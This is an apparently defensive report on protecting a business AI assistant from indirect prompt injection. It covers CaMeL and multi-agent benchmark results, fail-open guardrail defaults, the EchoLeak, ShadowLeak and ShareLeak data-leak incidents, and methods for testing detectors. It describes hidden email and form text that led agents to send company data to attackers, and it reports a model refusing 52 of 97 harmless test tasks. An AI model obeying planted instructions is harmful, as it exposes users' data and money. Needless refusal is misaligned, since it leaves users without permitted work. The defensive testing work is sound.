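Attack success and task completion rates can each mislead without the other. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Flash Lite completed 27.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 78.4% for GPT-4.1, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

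AgentDojo's standard attacks are also a fixed set, and they may no longer challenge the best models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without any added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune to attacks in general, because some attacks succeeded against every leading model included in large adaptive tests.

### Limiting the agent with CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that restricts what planted text can do without trying to detect it. It uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but it never reads the emails or files. The quarantined model reads them but has no tools. If a buyer asked the wholesaler's assistant to prepare payment for an overdue invoice, the program might look like this:

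```
invoice = find_invoice("packaging supplier", "overdue")
amount  = quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = supplier_record("packaging supplier").account
propose_payment(account, amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before any software opens the invoice, so a planted sentence can't add a fifth. The sentence could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong amount. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy before each tool call, such as "hold the payment if the amount differs from the order".

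*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports these attack success rates, with no such policies switched on:

| Model, October 2026 | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
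| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the middle column crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated the planted text as data but included it in a message that the second agent treated as an instruction. The extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Protecting each agent individually isn't enough, so a company that adds a second agent to a protected one should check the boundary between them.

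Agents complete fewer tasks when protected by CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The extension lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

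These results can't be compared directly with the 90% success rates against detectors, because the CaMeL tests used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 defences, and five of those researchers had helped design it. The case for CaMeL rests more on its structure than on these results. The privileged model doesn't read the invoice, however an attacker words it, whereas a detector has to recognise each new wording.

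That protection is strongest when the steps are known in advance. But if a buyer asks the assistant to process suppliers' requests to change their bank details, the program will copy an account number from an email into the supplier record. CaMeL would then carry out fraudulent requests as well as genuine ones, unless a policy required a person to approve every account number that came from an email.

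### Safeguards on and off in 2026

Anthropic's September card gives results with and without its injection probes, which screen tool results. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Setting, September 2026 | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
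| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the probes prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the attacks subtle enough to succeed against Sonnet 5 also tended to evade the probes. The number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded hardly changed for any of the three models, so against a patient attacker the probes mostly increased the number of attempts needed. That is still useful if someone notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender.

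The browser test used auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. The perfect score is limited evidence of security because the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the new safeguards.

Fable 5.1's coding result also shows how one guardrail can weaken another. A separate classifier detects requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among these. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so those 2,826 were not a random sample.

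VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports February 2026 results in which a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 tries would be practically certain, so every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. Calculations that treat attempts as independent can therefore overstate the danger of repeated attacks. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in September's computer-use test. If Anthropic also used 14 in February, the difference between the rates comes from only three scenarios.

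Gray Swan also runs a fixed benchmark, which in September had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Fable 5.1, tested without injection probes, had an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new attacks and Anthropic had changed which safeguards were active. Scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

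### From test scores to the purchasing inbox

Laboratory tests are useful for comparing defences under the same conditions. The wholesaler can reasonably conclude that Opus 5 is safer with probes than without them. It should be more careful about ranking models, because the order changes with the setting, and neither coding nor computer use closely resembles reading invoices. Without probes, Sonnet 5 resisted the coding attacks better than Fable 5.1, but in computer use Sonnet 5 let through 2.25% of attempts, compared with 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

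Tests also reveal weaknesses that a company can look for in its own system, such as false alarms on the word "ignore" or planted text that passes from one agent to another. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because one successful attack proves that the attack is possible.

The scores don't give the probability that the wholesaler will lose money. An 18.21% success rate for an attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test doesn't mean that 18% of malicious emails would work. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk discovery with each attempt. But they can take months, send the same email to thousands of companies, and profit from the few where it works.

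Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In one set of runs, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the simulated workplace with attacks, and it might refuse far less often in a real office. The wholesaler can measure false alarms on its own past email, but it can't use a benchmark to predict how many attackers will write to its purchasing inbox or how persistent they will be.

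## Evidence from deployed products and reported incidents

Laboratory tests measure a detector that is running and scores every text. In an office, the detector's server is sometimes down or slow, and the software that uses it must still handle incoming documents such as invoices. Vendors document what their products do in this case, and the defaults vary widely.

### What products do when a check gives no answer

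Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, has a content filter that classifies prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The calling program gets the answer with HTTP status 200, the normal code for success, and the only sign that filtering failed is an error entry among the filter results. An older version of the page, *Content filtering*, from the time of GPT-4o, describes the same behaviour, so this looks like a settled design choice.

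Microsoft recommends that developers check for the error entry. A program that finds it can discard the answer and so fail closed. But in Microsoft's examples of this failure, the enclosing field is named `content_filter_result` on the older page and `content_filter_results` on the newer one. A program that checks only for the wrong name finds no error and passes on unfiltered text.

The filter's main classifiers detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which are rare in supplier invoices, so an outage affecting only those classifiers would do the wholesaler little harm. A separate function detects indirect injection, and it requires the developer to mark which parts of the prompt are documents. If the wholesaler's developer pasted invoice text into the prompt without marking it, the filter could run normally and never check the invoice for planted instructions.

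Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets a company connect an outside threat detector that reviews each tool call before the agent makes it. The detector has one second to reply. According to Microsoft's setup instructions for this preview feature, administrators can choose what happens after an error or a late reply. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". Further down the same page, Microsoft writes in a note that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, without mentioning the setting. When it introduced the feature, Microsoft also wrote that the agent treats the lack of a timely reply as approval. The note may describe only the default, but a company that has chosen to block should check that calls are actually blocked.

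A detector built on a language model can take longer than one second to return a verdict. At the speed of Park and colleagues' judge, somewhere between 5% and 50% of verdicts would come too late, and the guardrail in Zhou and colleagues' shopping tests normally took longer than that even without an attack. Under the default setting, a company could pay for such a detector and still have only some of its tool calls reviewed.

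With Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, the customer's programmers decide what an application does when a guardrail check fails. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a call that assesses any text without invoking a model. If the call fails, the application gets an error. AWS's technical reference, *ApplyGuardrail*, directs programmers to Bedrock's general list of error codes, which includes 429 for an exceeded quota and 503 for a service that is temporarily unavailable. The software company MuleSoft sells a gateway policy that makes the same call and rejects the request after five seconds without a response, unless the customer switches on a fail-open option.

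LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program through which a company sends its requests to many models. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes an interface that fails closed by default, on the grounds that a guardrail is usually a security control. But LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a plug-in for the same gateway that fails open by default. A company that adds the plug-in after reading about the interface could easily assume the wrong default. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, whether the company's open-source library NeMo Guardrails fails open or closed depends on the engine, the provider and how the developer wrote the check.

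Ordinary infrastructure software has had this problem for years. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, can ask an outside service, called an admission webhook, to approve each change. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* lists failing closed as the default. Gatekeeper, a widely used policy checker that runs as one of these webhooks, fails open by default, as Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains for version 3.17.

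| Product | Default when there is no verdict | Can the operator change it? | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI filter | Open | No setting documented; the application can discard the answer | Status 200 with `content_filter_error` in the results |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, outside detector | Open after 1 second | Yes | None described for the user |
| AWS ApplyGuardrail | None; the application decides | Yes, in its own code | An error code, such as 429 or 503 |
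| MuleSoft policy for Bedrock | Closed after 5 seconds | Yes | Status 503 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Varies | Depends on the integration | Varies |
| LiteLLM generic interface | Closed | Yes, with two settings | An error to the caller; a critical log entry for each bypass |
| LiteLLM plug-in for Cygnal | Open after 30 seconds | Yes | `guardrail_failed_to_respond` in the log |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Closed after 10 seconds | Yes | A rejection, and a counter that gives the reason |
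| Gatekeeper | Open | Yes | A later audit lists what broke the rules |

Of the seven AI entries, three fail open by default, two fail closed and two have no fixed default. The selection is too small for the proportions to mean much, but it shows that a buyer can't assume a product called a guardrail will block anything when it breaks.

One reason Gatekeeper fails open is to avoid a deadlock that can also affect other fail-closed systems. If a Kubernetes cluster loses all its computers, including the ones that ran Gatekeeper, adding a new computer requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a new computer. Kubernetes never submits changes in the webhook settings to the webhooks themselves, so an administrator can always remove a broken one. The wholesaler would create a similar deadlock if the message telling the IT department that the detector was down had to pass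 through the detector.

Gatekeeper also relies on its audit to find whatever got in during an outage. This is reasonable for a misconfigured program, which an administrator can delete the next day, but it's a poor model for payments.

The Kubernetes counter is worth copying because it counts a webhook's rejections separately from failures to get an answer from it. The wholesaler needs the same distinction for its held emails.

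### Gaps beside the main setting

Two layers of software can have opposite defaults. The monitoring company Fiddler offers a detector that works through LiteLLM. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server, it blocks the request. But if the server receives the text and its internal check times out, Fiddler lets the text through unless the customer has set a separate option. Fiddler's sample configuration sets that option, so it blocks requests in both cases.

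A fail-open setting can also cover more than its owner intended. In a plug-in from the security company NeuralTrust, the setting lets text through unscreened after any reply other than a normal one. That includes codes 401 and 403, which usually mean a bad key or missing permission, and 429, which means an exhausted quota. A company that chose the setting to cover a two-minute network fault might therefore go without screening for a week because its key had expired. LiteLLM's generic interface offers a narrower setting that lets text through unscreened only when the guardrail's server is unreachable.

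The software company Mend has a guardrail library that continues by default when a check fails to run. It marks the result `execution_failed` and doesn't count it as a safety violation. That is accurate, since no violation was found, but a manager who watches only the violation count would see an unusually low number while the detector was broken.

API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, warns that its guardrails do not apply to file upload and download routes, whatever the fail-open setting. An invoice sent through one of these routes would need to be screened elsewhere.

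### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-known case of indirect injection in a deployed assistant. The security firm Aim Security found that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, collect other company data and send it out in a request the attacker could observe. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind, meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything.

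According to Aim Security, the attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions and its restrictions on outgoing links and images. These controls ran but did not block the attack, so a fail-closed setting would not have helped. Copilot also had access to far more of the organisation's content than the email's sender did. The rule about dropping privileges to the sender's level is meant to prevent this.

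*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in the hosted service and knew of no exploitation against customers. The damage was limited mainly because researchers found the flaw first. Central hosting also helped, because Microsoft could change the service without waiting for thousands of companies to install an update. Microsoft's public statement that it knew of no exploitation rests on its own logs, which outsiders can't examine.

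The flaw's severity is also uncertain. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Customers had nothing to patch in this case, but such a difference matters to a company that patches only critical flaws immediately, because it would treat the same flaw as urgent or routine depending on which score it read.

The fix also didn't end the problem. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes another chain of flaws, CVE-2026-42824, that exposed company data through the same assistant. The malicious links pointed to genuine Microsoft domains, so link filters and email security products were less likely to flag them. Microsoft has patched this chain as well.

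### ShadowLeak and the missing log entries

A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and a user's connected accounts, shows that a victim's own logs may contain little trace of an attack. In the demonstration, an email with hidden text led the agent to find sensitive material in a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. The agent had permission to read the inbox and visit web pages, and nothing effectively stopped it from passing inbox contents to the pages it visited.

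The service's own computers sent the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that it might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on company machines. Even an employer with excellent logs could have missed it. Employers need the service's own record of what the agent read and requested, and they should check before buying whether the vendor will supply it.

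Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025. A fix followed in early August and confirmation in September. There is no public evidence of victims, but the lack of customer reports is especially weak evidence that there were none, because customers had so little to examine.

### ShareLeak, where a safety check noticed the attack

In November 2025, Capsule Security reported a flaw in Copilot Studio that it named ShareLeak. An outside attacker could submit text through an online form to make an agent look up customer records and email them to the attacker. Claw Times, a news site that summarises other outlets' reporting, cites CSO Online as reporting that the form's text was not sanitised before it reached the model.

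Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that a later control, Microsoft's safety mechanisms, flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing, but the data left anyway. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* describes the same outcome. Neither account is first-hand, but if they are right, detection worked and enforcement failed. The software that should have stopped the email either never received the flag or didn't act on it. A test of the detector alone would have counted the attack as caught.

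Microsoft states in its documentation that Copilot Studio agents have built-in protection and block injected instructions at runtime. ShareLeak is a counterexample, at least for the version Capsule tested.

Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, 52 days after the report. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-21520, appeared a week later. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for it as not exploited. According to Adversa AI, Copilot Studio logs users' activities and conversations, but alerts about an agent's unusual behaviour require an outside detector, which is off by default, so an operator without one could have read the transcript afterwards but would have had no warning at the time.

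In all three leaks, software outside the model could have blocked the route the data took, even with the model fully deceived. ShareLeak used email, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used web requests. Such blocks can fail, as Copilot's restrictions on outgoing links did. For the wholesaler, the equivalent rule would let the assistant email supplier data only to addresses already in that supplier's record and bar it from making its own web requests. Unlike a detector, this rule doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

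### Attempts by people other than researchers

Unlike the three leaks, a case from December 2026 was not a demonstration. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been prompting AI agents for local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. It remains unclear how many agents complied and whether any guardrail stopped the prompts.

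Here a reputable supplier had planted the text for a purpose it considered legitimate. Security advice tends to describe injected text as the work of a fraudster, and a company might reasonably relax its screening for large, reputable suppliers. But the wholesaler should base its permissions on what a supplier has authority to ask for, and a good reputation doesn't give a supplier authority to read files on a buyer's computer.

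Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. This suggests that some people expect indirect prompt injection to be profitable, though it isn't evidence of losses.

### The little operating data that vendors publish

Buyers want to know how often a guardrail blocks real traffic, how long it takes and how often it is down, but vendors publish capacity limits and default settings much more readily than these results. NVIDIA declines to give general figures for delay or accuracy because they depend on the checks, models, hardware and traffic involved. That is a fair reason, but it means each customer has to measure them.

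*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (AWS, 2025) gives some of the few hard numbers. In February 2025, AWS raised its limit on ApplyGuardrail from 25 to 50 calls a second in two US regions. The limit for content filters rose from 25 to 200 text units (AWS's measure of text length) a second. These are vendor figures for how much a customer may send, and they don't measure how quickly the filters respond or how well they work.

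Fifty calls a second is ample for the wholesaler's 400 emails a day. A large retailer whose agents made 20 checks per task could start only two or three tasks a second before it reached the limit and began to get 429 errors. If its gateway let requests through after a 429 error, the most requests would go unchecked during the busiest hour of the year.

The site tianpan.co gives rough delays of 15 to 40 milliseconds for a small detector on its own hardware and under 90 milliseconds for a typical moderation classifier. These are far below the default timeouts above, which run from one to 30 seconds, so a vendor's choice of timeout is a poor guide to how fast a check normally is.

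The evidence on outages is mostly anecdotal. A post on tianpan.co describes a pattern in which the main model runs normally all night, but every request fails for 40 minutes because a safety classifier has timed out and the surrounding code turns each timeout into a refusal. The post names no company, so it is best read as an illustration.

The best published figure on wrong blocks in real use is Anthropic's 0.4% for its coding agent, which the company measured itself on its own staff's traffic. Such a figure can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing. According to tianpan.co, providers update hosted detectors on their own schedule, and a new version can change the block rate overnight.

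### How field evidence compares with the laboratory

Incident reports cover only what someone chose to disclose, and researchers concentrate on famous products, where a finding attracts attention. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. This indicates that skilled people looked for weaknesses and found them. It doesn't show how often ordinary companies are attacked, since researchers will never examine most of those companies' assistants.

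Successful defences are reported even less often. If a guardrail stopped 9,999 of 10,000 malicious emails, the public would probably hear only about the one that got through, but if it stopped 10 of 20 and the victims never noticed the rest, the public would hear nothing. Calculating a detection rate requires counting both the attacks that failed and the ones that succeeded. Companies rarely publish the first number and may not know the second.

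Software doesn't always follow its documentation. Kubernetes documents webhook timeouts of up to 30 seconds, but Red Hat's *Webhook OpenShift timeout set to 13s* records a bug in version 4.10 of its Kubernetes product in which the server gave up after 13 seconds regardless of the setting. An administrator who had allowed 20 seconds for a slow check would have had unexplained failures, or unchecked changes if the webhook was set to fail open. The defaults in the table therefore show only how the software is meant to behave until someone tests them by switching the check off and observing the result.

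Subject to those limits, field reports and laboratory tests both show that attackers who work on a particular target can get past its detector. Aim Security studied Copilot's defences and found a way through them, much as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did with published defences. Field reports also show a failure that detector benchmarks can't reveal. In ShareLeak, the detector's verdict was apparently right, but the email was sent anyway.

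Benchmark success rates, such as 1% or 18% per attempt, can't yet be compared with rates in the field, because nobody outside the vendors knows how many attempts there are. There is also almost no field evidence on the value of failing closed. None of the three leaks depended on a check that had timed out, and the clearest demonstration that an attacker can exploit a fail-open timeout remains Zhou and colleagues' experiment with ten shopping tasks. Such an attack on a product that fails open would leave at most an error entry in a response marked as successful, which the customer would find only by looking for it.

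## How to evaluate a guardrail before relying on it

The wholesaler needs to know whether its own assistant is safe to switch on. A vendor's documentation only describes how a guardrail should behave, and a benchmark score only measures how a detector did on other people's texts. The wholesaler can check whether the guardrail works with four tests, writing down a pass condition for each before running it so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

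| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Runs the detector on the company's own documents, 300 of them with planted instructions | It flags at least 270 of the 300, and at most 1% of harmless documents |
| Faults | Kills the check, delays it, corrupts its reply and fills its queue | Nothing goes through unchecked, and an alert reaches the purchasing manager within five minutes |
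| Harm | Runs whole tasks on material that contains attacks | No money or supplier data goes to the attacker, and the assistant completes at least 95% of the ordinary tasks that it completes without guardrails |
| Log | Carries out a scripted sequence of events | Every event appears once, in order and with the right outcome, and the agent can't alter any entry |

The detector can miss 30 attacks and still pass, because it will certainly miss some. The harm test allows no losses, because the limits applied after the detector should stop the attacks it misses.

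### Official methods are mostly drafts

The wholesaler has to set these pass marks itself. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say methods for evaluating agent security are "still evolving". They ask for regular attempts to bypass guardrails but don't give a procedure.

NIST has worked on parts of the problem this year. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft on automated benchmarks, intended partly for companies that deploy AI. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A Federal Register (2026) notice that month asked the public how to assess the security of agents. In March, NIST (2026) also called methods for monitoring deployed AI nascent.

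NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is the closest match to the wholesaler's needs. It introduces a four-stage method for building a customised assessment, which can cover agents. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover adversarial testing or agent evaluations. Both documents can help the wholesaler plan a test, but the wholesaler still has to choose which attacks and faults to include.

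### Detection on the company's own documents

Public test scores are a poor guide to how a detector will do on the wholesaler's material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to an agent, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the public collection BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It caught only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo.

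A single detector's false positive rate can vary widely between tests. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, it flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in an email task. Document length may explain part of the difference, but the wholesaler can't tell from these figures whether the rate for its invoices would be closer to 0.6% or 95%.

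The wholesaler's test set needs order records and memory notes as well as emails and invoices, because the detector has to screen all of them and may flag some kinds of text far more often than others. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails in Liu's test but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. One flag was enough to stop a task, so this detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks in which nothing malicious happened.

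Liu's method for building a labelled test set would also work for the wholesaler:

1. In a copy of the system, software repeats the lookups from past tasks and records everything the model would receive.
2. The tester plants an instruction where an outsider could write one, such as an invoice line or a delivery remark.
3. The software repeats the same lookups. Any output that has changed counts as malicious, and the rest count as harmless.

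Comparing outputs is more reliable than searching for the planted sentence, because software may break or reformat that sentence along the way. To vary the tests, the tester can use the attacker goals and capabilities in NIST's November draft taxonomy as a checklist.

Developers must use separate sets of documents to tune the detector, set its threshold and run the final test. The wholesaler might tune on mail from January to April, set the threshold on May's and test on June's. All versions of one planted attack should go into the same set, or the detector may recognise an attack in the test because it was tuned on another version. If developers adjust the detector after reading its June failures, June's mail becomes tuning data and the next test needs July's. NIST has applied the same principle in a model testing programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers. According to PYMNTS's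 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will initially cover models that process images and text.

Setting a guardrail's threshold on tidy sample text can produce far more false alarms than planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the underlying model. At those rates, the wholesaler would hold as many as 109 of its 400 daily emails instead of 20. They also found that some detectors with good overall scores missed most attacks of a particular kind, so the wholesaler should report detection rates separately for each kind of attack.

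The tester must also count the items on which the detector gives no verdict. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web content, leaves failed and malformed responses out of its main scores. Suppose the wholesaler's detector flags 270 of 300 malicious documents, passes 24 and gives no verdict on six. Without those six, the detection rate is 91.8%. In use, a fail-closed pipeline would stop 276 documents (92%), and a fail-open one would stop 270 (90%).

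### When nearly every alarm is false

Most alarms on the wholesaler's email would be false because attacks are so rare, and greater volume doesn't change that. Take a larger company that screens 100,000 documents a day, ten of them malicious, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 = 0.94%

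Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each takes about 34 hours of work a day. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm every two days and barely change the workload. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would make about 9% of alarms real. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of them to be real.

The alarms are still informative, since a flagged document is 94 times as likely to be malicious as a random one. The company could send flagged documents to a second, different check and alert staff only if that check flags them too. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, staff would see about nine true alarms and ten false ones a day. However, the second check would let through about one attack every two days that the first had caught.

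Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in real use. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a set of 945 model replies, 6.5% of them harmful. Even at that rate, 15 more false alarms and one more miss reduced the share of alarms that were real from 69% to 57%. A buyer should ask the vendor for the detection rate and the false positive rate, then combine them with the share of attacks in the buyer's own traffic to estimate what share of alarms would be real.

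### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

monthly cost = false alarms × cost of a review + missed attacks × loss per miss

Suppose the wholesaler receives 12,000 harmless emails and one malicious email a month, and that reviewing a false alarm costs £1 of a buyer's time. The error rates below are invented for the example.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Monthly cost if a miss loses £200 | If it loses £4,000 | If it loses £40,000 |
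|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 5% | £606 | £720 | £1,800 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 1% | £140 | £520 | £4,120 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 0.2% | £74 | £1,024 | £10,024 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.95 for the smallest loss, 0.80 for the middle one and 0.50 for the largest. The loss per miss depends on the rest of the pipeline. If the rule on bank accounts and the manager's approval stop 19 of every 20 attacks that the detector misses, an average loss per miss of £4,000 falls to £200. The wholesaler can then use a less sensitive detector that interrupts staff less often.

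The number of attacks is the least certain figure, so the wholesaler should repeat the calculation with a higher number. With ten attacks a month at £4,000 each, the totals match those in the last column, and the best threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.50.

### Breaking the check on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure and observing how the rest of the system responds. The tester works in a copy of the pipeline connected to a dummy mail server and a dummy bank. During each fault, the tester sends one harmless invoice and one with planted instructions.

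| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen | What a fail-open pipeline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the check | Stop it before the invoice arrives, during the examination and just before it replies | The pipeline holds the invoice and examines it again after the restart | Logs the error and continues |
| Delay it | With a ten-second limit, make it reply after 9, 11 and 30 seconds | The pipeline accepts the 9-second verdict and ignores the other two | Continues at the limit, or accepts a late "allow" |
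| Corrupt its reply | Return nothing, half a record, "allow" inside a sentence, or a verdict on another invoice | The pipeline holds the invoice each time | Finds the word "allow" and releases it |
| Fill its queue | Send more documents than it can examine | New invoices wait, and the payment rule keeps working | Skips the check to clear the backlog |

The harmless invoice is also the control, so the tester first sends it with nothing broken, and it should pass. If the pipeline holds it without a fault, holding it during the fault doesn't show that the pipeline fails closed. The log should also give the fault as the reason for each hold, because a pipeline might hold the malicious invoice based on its score and release the harmless one unchecked.

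Guardrails also produce corrupted replies without a tester's intervention. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten guardrail models and had to add a category for replies in which a model wrote content for the user instead of a safety verdict. Real replies like these are good test material because they are probably stranger than anything a tester would invent.

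Because a customer can't switch off a vendor's hosted filter, it can replace the filter with a small stand-in program that returns the vendor's documented errors. For the Azure filter, these include the response with status 200 and an error entry among the results. For other services, the stand-in should return the codes for an exhausted quota, an expired key and an unavailable server. The tester should then repeat the test with the supplier database and the log, because the payment gate depends on both.

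After each fault, the tester restores the service and counts the invoices. If 200 went in, the number released after a check plus the number on hold must come to 200. A lower total means the pipeline has lost an invoice, and a higher total means it has processed one twice. The dummy bank's record will show whether the pipeline also paid that invoice twice.

### Harm that gets through

The harm test scores what happened in the mail server and the bank, so an alert raised after the money has gone doesn't count as a success. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies this rule to its own defence, using a separate program to check for the attack's effects. A test like this would have caught the fault reported in ShareLeak, where a safety check flagged the request but the data left anyway.

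The wholesaler should run the test twice, once with the detector working and once with it forced to answer "allow" to everything, as if it missed every attack. Suppose that in the first run 24 of the 300 planted instructions reach the assistant and cause no harm. In the second run all 300 reach it, and the account rule blocks every false payment, but two replies send negotiated prices to a stranger. The first run was likely to miss that gap because only 24 attacks got through. A fixed rule on where the assistant may send prices would close it.

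An average over different attacks can hide how often the serious ones succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five attacker goals that an agent carried out 57% of the time on average. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program and stealing files, and their success rates varied widely. The wholesaler should report false payments, leaked prices, altered records and misleading summaries separately, because it might tolerate a few misleading summaries but none of the other three.

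The harm test must also measure how the guardrails affect ordinary work. The test protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended agent, how often it asks for approval, and how much delay the defence adds. The wholesaler should run each ordinary task several times because results vary between runs.

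### Comparing the log with a script

To test the log, the tester needs a list of events that certainly happened. A short script might run as follows:

| Time | Scripted event | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The tester sends a harmless invoice | Source, file hash, score and "pass" |
| 09:05 | The tester sends one that the detector is known to flag | Score, threshold and "hold" |
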